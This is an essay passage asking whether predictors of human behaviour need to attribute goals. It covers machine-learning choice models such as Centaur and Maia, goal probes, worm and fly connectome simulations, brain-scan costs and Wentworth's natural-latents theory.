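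Some of what the unconstrained network learned may have little to do with how people value gambles. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, noticed that when one gamble was plainly better, choices in this dataset were skewed towards 50:50. They suspected that these participants chose more noisily than those in other studies, and a model with added decision noise supported this. Problems with a plainly better gamble are also among those where prospect theory did worst compared with the network. Part of the network's lead may therefore come from learning how careless these participants were, which wouldn't help it predict more careful people.

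Flexible networks have also predicted choices that require people to think about each other. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, where each player's earnings depend on both players' choices. A deep network predicted these decisions more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did.

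### A driver who slows down to avoid a crash

In all these tests, the new problems were of the same kind as the old ones. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) reports that black-box algorithms predicted better than expected utility and prospect theory within the domain they had trained on, but worse in a new domain.

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen in an experiment with simulated cars. A robot car was on a three-lane road, with trucks ahead of it in the middle and right lanes and a simulated human driver coming up behind. The robot did best by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who would then slow down to make room. The simulated human was a program that chose its moves by weighing progress, comfort, lane position and the risk of a collision.

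One version of the robot assumed that the human was pursuing these goals and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each mattered. Another used a neural network that predicted the human's movements directly. Both started with data from the human driving alone. The first version merged in front almost immediately, because it predicted that a driver who dislikes collisions would brake for a car that pulled in ahead. The network's data included no examples of the human reacting to another car, so it predicted no reaction, and the robot waited for the human to pass.

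More data didn't necessarily help. Swamy and colleagues gave the network examples of the human near a car moving at constant speed, and then let the robot gather its own data. But the robot never tried to merge in front, so it collected no data on what would happen if it did. The network reached a similar level only when it also had data from a robot that was already driving optimally, and it still needed about ten times as many examples. A count of the woman's past turns failed in the same way when her street closed.

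The simulated human was pursuing the goals that the first robot assumed, which gave that robot an advantage. Swamy and colleagues therefore tried eight other drivers, including one with blind spots, one who planned only a step ahead and one who wanted to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based robot earned more reward at first. With enough data, the network caught up in most cases but didn't overtake the goal-based robot.

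The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would give way, so the robot merged, and merging happened to pay off in the long run. This result therefore doesn't show that the goal-based predictions were better. The goal-based model also did better when Swamy and colleagues trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, though its mistakes may again have helped. They expect black-box models to do better in general, given enough of the right data.

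This isn't direct evidence about people, since no people took part. But it explains why attributing a goal can help an observer predict behavior in a situation the observer has never seen. A predictor with an accurate simulation of the driver wouldn't need to attribute a goal.

### One model for 160 experiments

A predictor trained on many kinds of experiment might have less trouble with new situations. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built one called Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on text versions of 160 psychological experiments. The data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it continued to work when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or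 structure, or moved to a new domain.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for what existing theories had missed. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts recommended each one. Some experts were more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers scored this rule and Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the log loss in nats plus two for each fitted parameter, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

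They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert recommended it. A revised rule that took a weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. So a readable half-page model can sometimes match a network with 70 billion parameters, once somebody knows what to put in it. But the rule includes nothing about what the participants want, so this result supports a simpler device hypothesis.

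*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes two successors to Centaur. Socrates was trained on large social surveys, and HumanLLM was trained on social media. GeCCo instead uses a language model to write short, readable programs that predict people's choices. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models that researchers wrote by hand.

*Cross-Centaur* (2026) presents a model that predicts what a person will do in one experiment from what they did in another. In one of the published comparisons, its log loss was 0.110 lower than Centaur's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.070 to 0.170. To predict across tasks, a model has to use something about the person that carries over, which could be a dislike of risk or just a habit of choosing the first option.

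### Told to choose option A

The claim that Centaur models human thinking is much more controversial than the claim that it predicts human choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably do well on any data with statistical regularities, human or not, so it models behaviour but not cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can seem equivalent if we judge them only by their outputs. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur faced no severe tests and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions.

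In one such test, Neuroscience News reports, researchers told Centaur to "Choose Option A" and concluded from its answers that it wasn't processing the instructions. Instructions give participants in a psychology experiment their goal, and a person told to choose A would presumably choose A. A predictor that inferred participants' goals, and then their choices from those goals, should have changed its predictions to match. Centaur seems to have relied at least partly on cues that usually went with particular choices, much as the noughts-and-crosses player relies on a table that is useless when the rules are reversed.

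Centaur's failure to follow this strange instruction counts against treating its high scores as evidence that it represents a participant's goal. But the failure doesn't show that Centaur never does so, because its training may not have included anything quite like the instruction.

The Centaur team didn't respond to Live Science's questions about the critique before it published its report. When the original paper came out, Whalen quoted Binz in The Debrief as saying that other researchers still needed to validate the model. The paper leaves turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step. It also reports that Centaur's internal activity matched brain activity slightly better than Llama's did when people read sentences, but the improvement in correlation was only 0.007 and came from five participants, so it is very weak evidence that Centaur and the brain work in the same way.

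### Human chess moves, including the bad ones

The goal is easier to state in chess. Unlike ordinary chess programs, the Maia models predict the move that a human of a given strength will play, including mistakes. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the latest model, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions after a player had run short of time.

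| Model | Moves predicted correctly | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million |

A score of 57 per cent is better than it may sound, because nobody could get close to 100 per cent from this information. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur won't always play the same move in the same position. The paper describes a gain of 2.5 percentage points as about half of Maia's lead over Stockfish, the world's strongest chess engine, in predicting amateurs' moves.

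That puts the lead at only about five points. Stockfish is close to a pure agent hypothesis, in which the player wants to win and hardly ever makes a mistake. Amateurs often make mistakes, so a hypothesis that allowed for them should predict their moves better, and the value of ignoring goals may be smaller still. Maia-3 also doesn't ignore goals entirely, because it takes both players' ratings as inputs. A rating summarises how well someone plays to win, rather like the error rate in Orseau and colleagues' agent hypotheses.

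Maia-3 also takes as input the seven positions before the current one. Monroe and colleagues found that this improved its predictions substantially, while going back further made no significant difference. Earlier positions would be almost no help in predicting a perfect player, who needs to know only the current position and a few details such as whether castling is still allowed. For a human, they may reveal a plan or a weakness, or just which side of the board the player has been looking at.

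The percentage of moves predicted correctly hides some of the difference between predictors. If Maia's first choice is the move played, the prediction counts as correct whether Maia gave that move a probability of 0.35 or 0.95, although the log losses are 1.05 and 0.05 nats. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that the measure misses the natural variability of human play. It also notes that Maia and Maia-2 model groups of players with similar ratings rather than individuals. According to *Matilda* (2026), adjusting Maia to a single player improved its accuracy by four or five percentage points, but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games, the adjustment often made the predictions worse.

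### Reading a goal out of a predictor

A network with no explicit reference to goals might still represent them. Researchers look for such representations by recording the network's internal activity on many examples and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from that activity, such as whether White's queen is under threat. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activity contains information about that fact.

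But the network might not use it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) showed that chess concepts can be easy to read from Maia-2's network yet hardly influence its moves. They collected over a million positions where the model blunders when set to imitate a weak player and finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. They then trained probes for 172 concepts, including threats to particular pieces. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and the strength setting made almost no difference to their accuracy. But when the setting was too low for Maia-2 to find the best move, the model failed to deal with the relevant concept 93.7 per cent of the time.

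Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer to find out whether the information could support better moves. At the weakest settings, this raised the share of positions where the model found the best move from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. They also tried strengthening the internal features associated with each concept, which raised the share from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3. These interventions show that the information can affect moves, which a probe alone can't show. They don't show how the original model chose its moves, and Jiao and colleagues don't claim they do.

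A threat to a queen, though, is a fact about the board, not about what anyone wants. Probing Maia for the desire to win would be difficult because a probe learns by comparing examples that differ, and nearly everyone in the data is trying to win. To check whether the network distinguishes players who want to win from those who don't, researchers would need games in which some people were trying to lose or were letting a child win.

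*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a probe for something closer to a goal. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a target in a grid, and probes of its internal activity estimated the remaining distance to within about three steps on average. But this target was the model's own, and a system can track its own target without representing anyone else's.

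The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). The researchers trained a six-layer network only to predict the behaviour of agents that visited a series of places in a small grid, and never told it which place an agent was heading for. A probe could identify the current subgoal about 30 per cent of the time in the early layers and about 50 per cent of the time from the middle of the network onwards. Perfect accuracy may be impossible, because an agent's first few steps often fit several destinations. Close to the output, the probes did worse in networks that had trained for longer, possibly because the last layers mostly need to represent the next move, and the network has already used the subgoal to predict it.

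That is good evidence that a predictor can learn to represent goals without being explicitly trained to. But the network learned from behaviour much simpler than a person's, and the probe results don't establish how much it relied on the subgoals. A researcher could test this by changing the represented subgoal and checking whether the predicted route also changed.

Probes can also miss information. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier couldn't, and they argue that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. But the weights completely determine what each network does, so anyone could run it on examples from both tasks and see which it was good at. The classifier's failure shows that goals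 can be hard to read from a static description even when the information is there, which matters for brain scans too.

### What a scan would add

The predictors in these studies use roughly the information a well-informed human observer would have, such as the gambles or the board and perhaps the person's earlier choices. They beat goal-based theories that use the same information, mostly by small margins. When the same amateur plays two different moves in the same position, Maia-3 has to divide its probability between them. An observer who could scan the workings of the player's brain might see which move the player had noticed, and wouldn't need 5,000 games to learn how that player differs from others.

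We can't estimate the size of this advantage by training Maia or Centaur on more behaviour. These experiments don't show whether a real scan could leave as little as 0.1 bits per choice unexplained, as in the earlier example, or whether it would help device hypotheses more than agent hypotheses. Experiments on animals whose neural wiring is known come closer to testing this, because the predictor starts from the mechanism.

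## Animals simulated from their wiring diagrams

Biologists have traced nearly all the wiring in a small worm's nervous system and in the fruit fly's brain, and they have built simulations of both. If knowing the mechanism makes goals unnecessary for prediction, we should see that in these animals first.

### What the map leaves out

An animal's wiring diagram, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They chemically preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

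The images show where the synapses are but reveal much less about how strongly they act, which depends on molecules the microscope mostly can't see. They also miss neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can travel between neurons without a synapse, and often miss gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. Earlier maps left out how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. A fly map published in *Nature* in June 2026 begins to fill that gap, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

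A connectome also doesn't record what the neurons were doing. The scan imagined earlier captured a woman's brain as she put on her coat, but a connectome would show only how her brain was wired, and researchers couldn't make it until after her death.

### A worm with 300 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after fifteen years of work. They had to combine images of several worms, and their map had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. The paper also says that wiring alone may not be enough to understand how a nervous system works.

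So far, no one has reproduced a worm's full behaviour from its wiring diagram alone. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet follow a scent or learn. BAAIWorm (2024) simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do. But its builders adjusted the strengths of the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than deriving them from the wiring.

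Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested the wiring most directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from signals that bypass the synapses.

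Newer models only partly address this. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core group of the neurons involved in movement, while *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* covers more of the wiring but leaves out signals that bypass synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex, so one worm's connectome is an imperfect guide to another's.

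Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. If more data kept reducing the errors at the same rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks would still be predicting neural activity rather than where the worm goes.

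Zanichelli and colleagues, who review all this work on the mechanism, still describe the worm's behaviour partly by what it is looking for. When its food disappears, it follows a "search strategy", turning sharply to explore nearby before it ranges further away. Males leave food to look for mates. Worms also approach smells they have learned to associate with food and avoid those they associate with harm. The hypothesis that the worm is trying to stay fed and unhurt predicts that it will start to avoid a pleasant smell if an experimenter starts pairing that smell with something harmful. BAAIWorm can't predict this, because the only behaviour it simulates so far is following chemicals.

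That doesn't make the worm an agent under Orseau and colleagues' definition. The description "it avoids smells it has met together with harm" is also short and predicts the same change without mentioning a goal. For an animal this simple, a goal may add little to a list of habits, as with the mouse that only ever goes right. The detailed simulation currently predicts this change less well than either description.

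### Sugar on a fly's tongue

The fly simulation has been more successful. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rises or falls with its inputs and leaks back towards a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets, and the voltage of each neuron it connects to changes in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether that voltage rises or falls depends on software's prediction of which chemical the firing neuron releases.

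Shiu and colleagues took all the electrical properties from earlier research except the effect of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same throughout the brain. They treated all neurons as the same type of cell and ignored their shapes. The model has no gap junctions, no neuropeptides and no internal states such as hunger, and no neuron fires until something stimulates it.

The researchers mainly used the model to study feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the model's success depends on the real wiring.

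They then compared the model's predictions with real flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off:

| What the model had to predict | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known feeding neurons respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Activating those neurons makes MN9 fire | 10 | 8 |
| Whether activating a type of neuron extends the proboscis | 106 | 101 |
| Silencing a neuron weakens the response to water | 6 | 5 |
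| Silencing a neuron doesn't weaken the response to water | 5 | 4 |

In total, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions were for the 106 types of neuron in the third row. Only 14 of those types caused the proboscis to extend, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 87 per cent of them. Without that row, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

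Log loss is a fairer measure. A forecaster who knew only that 14 of the 106 types worked would lose about 41 nats in total. One who also had the model's answers, and knew how often each answer was right, would lose about 20. Both losses are slightly too low because they use frequencies from the same experiment, but the wiring clearly helped. The hypothesis that the fly wants sugar wouldn't have helped, because we can't infer from it which neurons move the proboscis.

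The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions, which contradicted earlier research suggesting that these neurons drew flies towards low concentrations of salt.

The model also made a prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. Synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups should activate it.

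The model's failures mostly involved features it leaves out. For example, activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, possibly because Phantom silences another neuron that normally holds the response back. In the model, that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* points out that most published connectome models have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. The Ir94e result is an exception, but extending a proboscis is much simpler than deciding where to live.

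### Giving the fly a body

In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues also published a detailed simulation of the fly's body that walks and flies like a real fly, including rapid turns. An artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies controls the body, so the simulation doesn't test whether the fly's own wiring would produce these movements.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly by connecting his brain model to a simulated body. According to DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), events in the virtual world stimulate sensory neurons in the model, and a few chosen neurons control the body. Two steer, one sets the forward speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis. The connection between brain and body was the new part, but Eon had released only the code for the brain when The Decoder's *Startup claims first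 full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared.

Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts the underlying model's accuracy at 95 per cent. That matches the 101 correct answers out of 106 in the table, but it isn't the overall accuracy, and it doesn't measure how well the embodied fly behaves.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint showed why lifelike movement is weak evidence for a simulated brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on the worm's connectome to the body of a fly. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network that turned the worm network's activity into commands for the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Worms don't have legs, so the skill must have come largely from the second network. Without Eon's code, outsiders couldn't check how much of its fly's walking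 came from the body model, so they couldn't tell how far the same criticism applied.

More demonstrations followed when researchers released a connectome of the male fly's whole central nervous system. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined videos of supposed fly brains playing computer games and found that most of the demonstrations with available source code didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator admitted that it had trained too heavily on a single track and couldn't play others.

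### Why fly researchers still talk about hunger

Shiu and colleagues know the fly's wiring as well as anyone, but they still write about feeding, foraging and attraction, partly because these descriptions help them choose what to explain. Sapkal and colleagues, for example, used the model to find neurons that stop a fly from walking when it tastes sugar. It makes sense for an animal looking for food to stop when it finds some, and the wiring showed which neurons make that happen. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (2026), Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues trace the circuits behind grooming and describe the movements as "aimed" at the place where something touched the fly.

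Hunger also predicts differences that the model can't. The model represents a fly that has just eaten and one that hasn't with the same wiring, so it gives the same forecast for both. Someone who knows which fly is hungry can expect it to be keener on sugar and to choose a cooler place, since hungry flies often do. A single latent variable therefore helps to predict two different kinds of behaviour.

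A better simulation would need a variable that does the same job. Shiu and colleagues had already found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to, while thirst adjusts the water-sensing ones. Adding these effects to the model would probably improve its forecasts. We could then call the new variable either a goal or a chemical setting, as with the parts in Steiner's model of a person.

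None of the 164 tests compared the wiring with a foraging model that gave its own probabilities, so we don't know which would better predict the fly's ordinary behaviour. The wiring is clearly better for predicting what happens when someone switches a neuron on, but hunger is more useful for predicting which of two flies will eat.

### The price of a human brain

Scaling this up to people would take an enormous amount of work. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the original release included 104 fully corrected cells out of about 16,000. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each one. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 150 million people about a year of full-time work.

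Better software is reducing the cost quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. They expect a comprehensive programme for the mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, to need between $100 million and $1 billion. They don't give a total for a human brain, but we can scale their figures by the number of neurons:

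| Requirement | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and reconstruction | $120 billion, from the cheapest mouse estimate | $8.6 trillion, at $100 per neuron |
| Storage for the images | 128 exabytes, at 25 nanometres | 2.8 zettabytes, at 10 nanometres |
| Memory to run a simulation | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

The dollar figures could easily be too low, because human neurons are large and complicated. Compression could reduce the storage by a factor of up to 128. Even assuming fairly simple neurons, the simulation would need the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest graphics processors in the report. Nobody knows how much more detail a faithful simulation would need.

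Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that speed, a simulation started ten seconds before the woman leaves her office would take 11 to 20 minutes to reach the moment she leaves. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the connections from brain scans such as MRI. Their model has 47.8 trillion synapses, compared with an estimated 164 trillion in the human neocortex alone.

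A simulation like this shows that the hardware can simulate that many neurons, but it can't predict which way a particular woman will turn. Whether a good simulation of her would make her goals unnecessary for prediction is an empirical question. Present simulations can't settle it, because the fly model uses real wiring but doesn't include hunger, and the human model doesn't use real wiring.

Recording a few neurons in a living person is already possible and takes far less computing than simulating a brain. Khanna and colleagues recorded 272 neurons across five people and found activity that reflected the structure of words before the people said them. Neuralink's implant, which has 1,024 electrodes, lets paralysed people control a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. Its software only has to work out where the person wants the cursor to go, and the person is trying to help.

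## A superhuman world model with a limited computing budget

Lu and colleagues' brain simulation would need about 900,000 graphics processors to run one person's brain in real time, assuming its speed rose in proportion to the number of processors. A town of 10,000 people would take about nine billion. A predictor could know far more than any human and still lack the computing power for that. It would have to summarise people, and its summaries might or might not include what those people want.

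### Trees, people and values

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that they probably would. His first example is trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but it doesn't label them, so anyone looking for a tree would have to work out which molecules belonged to it. Yet researchers have found neural networks, trained only to predict, in which a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons responds to trees.

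According to Wentworth, most details of a tree make no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise drowns out their effects. The concept "tree" summarises the information that survives. A predictor that can't pass the position of every molecule from one part of its calculation to another can pass this summary instead. He calls such a concept a natural abstraction.

Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction, and human values to be part of the information it carries, as the branching pattern is for a tree. Human values look like a poor candidate for a natural abstraction because evolution put them together from many rules of thumb that helped our ancestors reproduce, but he answers that trees are just as messy inside. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values.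 If they do, he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that training on imperfect data about what people want would produce a system that uses this representation, which puts the chance of both at about 10 per cent.

He later said that nearly everyone he had talked to had missed the distinction between human values and the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He is confident that those things are natural abstractions, and raised his estimate for this to at least 85 per cent. He is much less confident about human values themselves, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what a tree is. He also said that the original 70 per cent was about the things people care about, although the essay gives it for human values. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes the things people care about as latent variables in people's models of the world,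 which are inputs to their values.

The correction weakens the argument considerably. A predictor could have excellent concepts of home, bread and rain, and use them in a device hypothesis that doesn't include wanting. But disagreement between cultures is little evidence of whether the predictor would track what one woman is trying to do this evening. People also differ in what they are trying to do, and a latent variable is a good way to record those differences.

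A reviewer of the essay noted that the argument applies only to models that don't take too much computing, because a model that could accurately simulate human brains would bypass the concept. Wentworth had made much the same point about physics simulations, which need no abstractions because they track every detail. He doesn't expect any real system to have that capacity soon. His argument therefore applies to predictors with limited computing, but not to Nozick's Martians.

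### When one model's concepts carry over to another

Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on a more precise version. Suppose that Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners, an example from *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026). What is in the room is a natural latent for their two video feeds if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know what is in the room, neither feed tells us anything more about the other.
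- Redundancy: we can work out what is in the room from either feed alone.

Neither condition has to hold exactly. The mediation error is how many bits of information the two feeds still share once we know the latent. The redundancy error is how many bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after we see only one feed.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two predictors that may use completely different latent variables. They assume that both predictors divide the data into the same two parts and assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in them, and that each predictor's latent variables make the two parts independent. They prove that if the first predictor's latent is also redundant, it is a function of the second predictor's latent variables, so anyone who knew those variables could in principle calculate it.

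They also prove that no other latents have this guarantee. The second predictor could use either part of the data as its latent variable, since once we know that part, the other part adds no information about it. So if we can calculate a latent from every possible alternative, we must be able to calculate it from each part alone.

When mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about the first predictor's latent is at most the mediation error of the second predictor's variables plus twice the redundancy error.

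### Red or blue

Suppose that a person has one of two goals, red or blue, which are equally likely and stay the same on Monday and Tuesday. Each day she heads for her goal with probability 0.99 and for the other colour with probability 0.01, and her mistakes on the two days are unrelated. Before we see anything, our uncertainty about her goal is 1 bit. After one day, it is

−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits

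She goes the same way on both days about 98 per cent of the time, so her choices on the two days share about 0.86 bits of information. Suppose a predictor has a variable *M* that accounts for all of this shared information, so that her choices are independent once we know *M*. We can show that *M* must nearly determine her goal, even if whoever built the predictor never thought about goals.

The uncertainty about the goal that remains once we know *M* has two parts. The first is what would still remain if we also saw Monday's walk. This is at most 0.081 bits, because no more than that remains after seeing Monday's walk alone. The second is the uncertainty that seeing Monday's walk would remove. Once we know *M*, Monday's walk carries no information about Tuesday's, so it can remove only uncertainty about the goal that would remain after seeing Tuesday's walk, which is also at most 0.081 bits.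 The total is at most 0.16 bits, so someone who knew *M* could guess the goal correctly at least 92 per cent of the time.

| What *M* is | Bits the two days still share | Bits of uncertainty about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 1 |
| The goal | 0 | 0 |
| Monday's direction | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both directions | 0 | 0.02 |
| Any other variable that makes the days independent | 0 | at most 0.16 |

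*M* could also be the complete state of her brain on Sunday night. If that state makes the two days independent, it too must determine her goal to within 0.16 bits. If it also fixes which way she will go on both days, the limit is 0.02 bits, because it contains at least as much information as the two directions.

More data makes the guarantee much stronger. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large parts. If we compare two working weeks instead of two days, and her goal stays the same throughout, one week's five walks leave only about 0.00008 bits of uncertainty about her goal. Anything that makes the two weeks independent must determine her goal to within 0.00016 bits.

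Because of the 1 per cent error rate, her goal isn't an exact natural latent. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* points out that this much noise is enough to rule out exact natural latents. According to *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), there is in general no such thing as "the thing two variables share". Here, we can't infer anything about the two days' common cause with certainty from one day alone, because either direction on Monday could go with either on Tuesday. Her goal is still a good approximation because both of its errors are small.

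### Information that is hard to read

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't show that the predictor calculates the goal, or that we could extract it with little computation. Suppose the predictor stores the result of a coin toss, and then a second bit that is 1 if the toss matches her goal (heads with red, tails with blue) and 0 otherwise. The two bits together determine her goal, but neither bit alone gives any information about it. A probe that only takes a weighted sum of activity would fail to find it. Nobody would design a predictor this way, but it would satisfy the theorem.

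The calculation could be far more complicated in a brain simulation, and even a bacterium is difficult. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth explains how *E. coli* finds sugar. Molecules on its surface gain and lose phosphate groups in a way that tracks whether the sugar concentration is rising. If it is, the bacterium keeps swimming, and otherwise it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists can simulate the chemistry, but they understand the bacterium by thinking of it as an agent. Wentworth says they have no general way to derive its goal from the equations.

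*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme case in which a faithful translation of human concepts into the AI's native ontology (the concepts its best model of the world uses) is too long to fit inside the AI. The goal could still be a function of the AI's variables, but nobody could use that function.

Wentworth and Lorell do give a reason to expect a representation that is easier to read. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts of the data independent, so a predictor that can pass only a little information from one stage of its calculation to the next should often represent it directly. If a predictor has received hours of video of Monday and can pass on one bit for predicting Tuesday, that bit should be "red" or "blue". This is an intuition they haven't proved. The network that learned to represent the subgoals of agents in a grid without being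 given them is some evidence for it.

The bit could also record a habit. The theorem is only about information, so under it "she wants to get to red" and "she always walks towards red" are the same bit. They lead to different predictions only if the predictor uses them differently, such as by working out a detour when the road to red is closed.

### After reading the scan

The theorem assumes that both predictors make the same predictions, which is no longer true once one of them has a brain scan. An observer without a scan gives red a probability of 0.5 on Monday. If she goes to red, the observer raises the probability for Tuesday to 0.98. A predictor whose scan shows that her goal is red gives 0.99 for each day from the start, and Monday's walk doesn't change its forecast for Tuesday.

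For the predictor with the scan, the two days are already independent. It needs no latent variable to explain why they agree, so the theorem does not constrain the rest of its model.

Part of the result still holds if we consider what this predictor would have expected before it read the scan. Its forecasts, averaged over every scan it might have received, should match those of the observer without one. The scan then plays the role of *M*, and if it makes the days independent, it must nearly determine the goal. So the scan contains the information about what she wants. A designer might not find that information in the predictor's model, and would need a way to decode the scan.

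A small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two observers of a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would convert either of them. Yet the natural latent is the entire million-bit message for the first observer and nothing for the second. If 50 bits of evidence can change the latent that much, a scan of 10¹⁴ bits certainly could.

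One reader replied that this might be how things should work. If neuroscientists have two competing theories of the brain and a single experiment decides between them, they may be right to start dividing up the brain in a completely different way. That seems fair, but it doesn't help a designer who was relying on the AI to keep the old concepts.

Wentworth says that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff's prior over programs avoids the problem. Another reader objected that the observers in that version still have to see the same data, and that the error grows by the length of any extra information one of them has. If so, the scan would make the guarantee worthless.

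### Talk about wants

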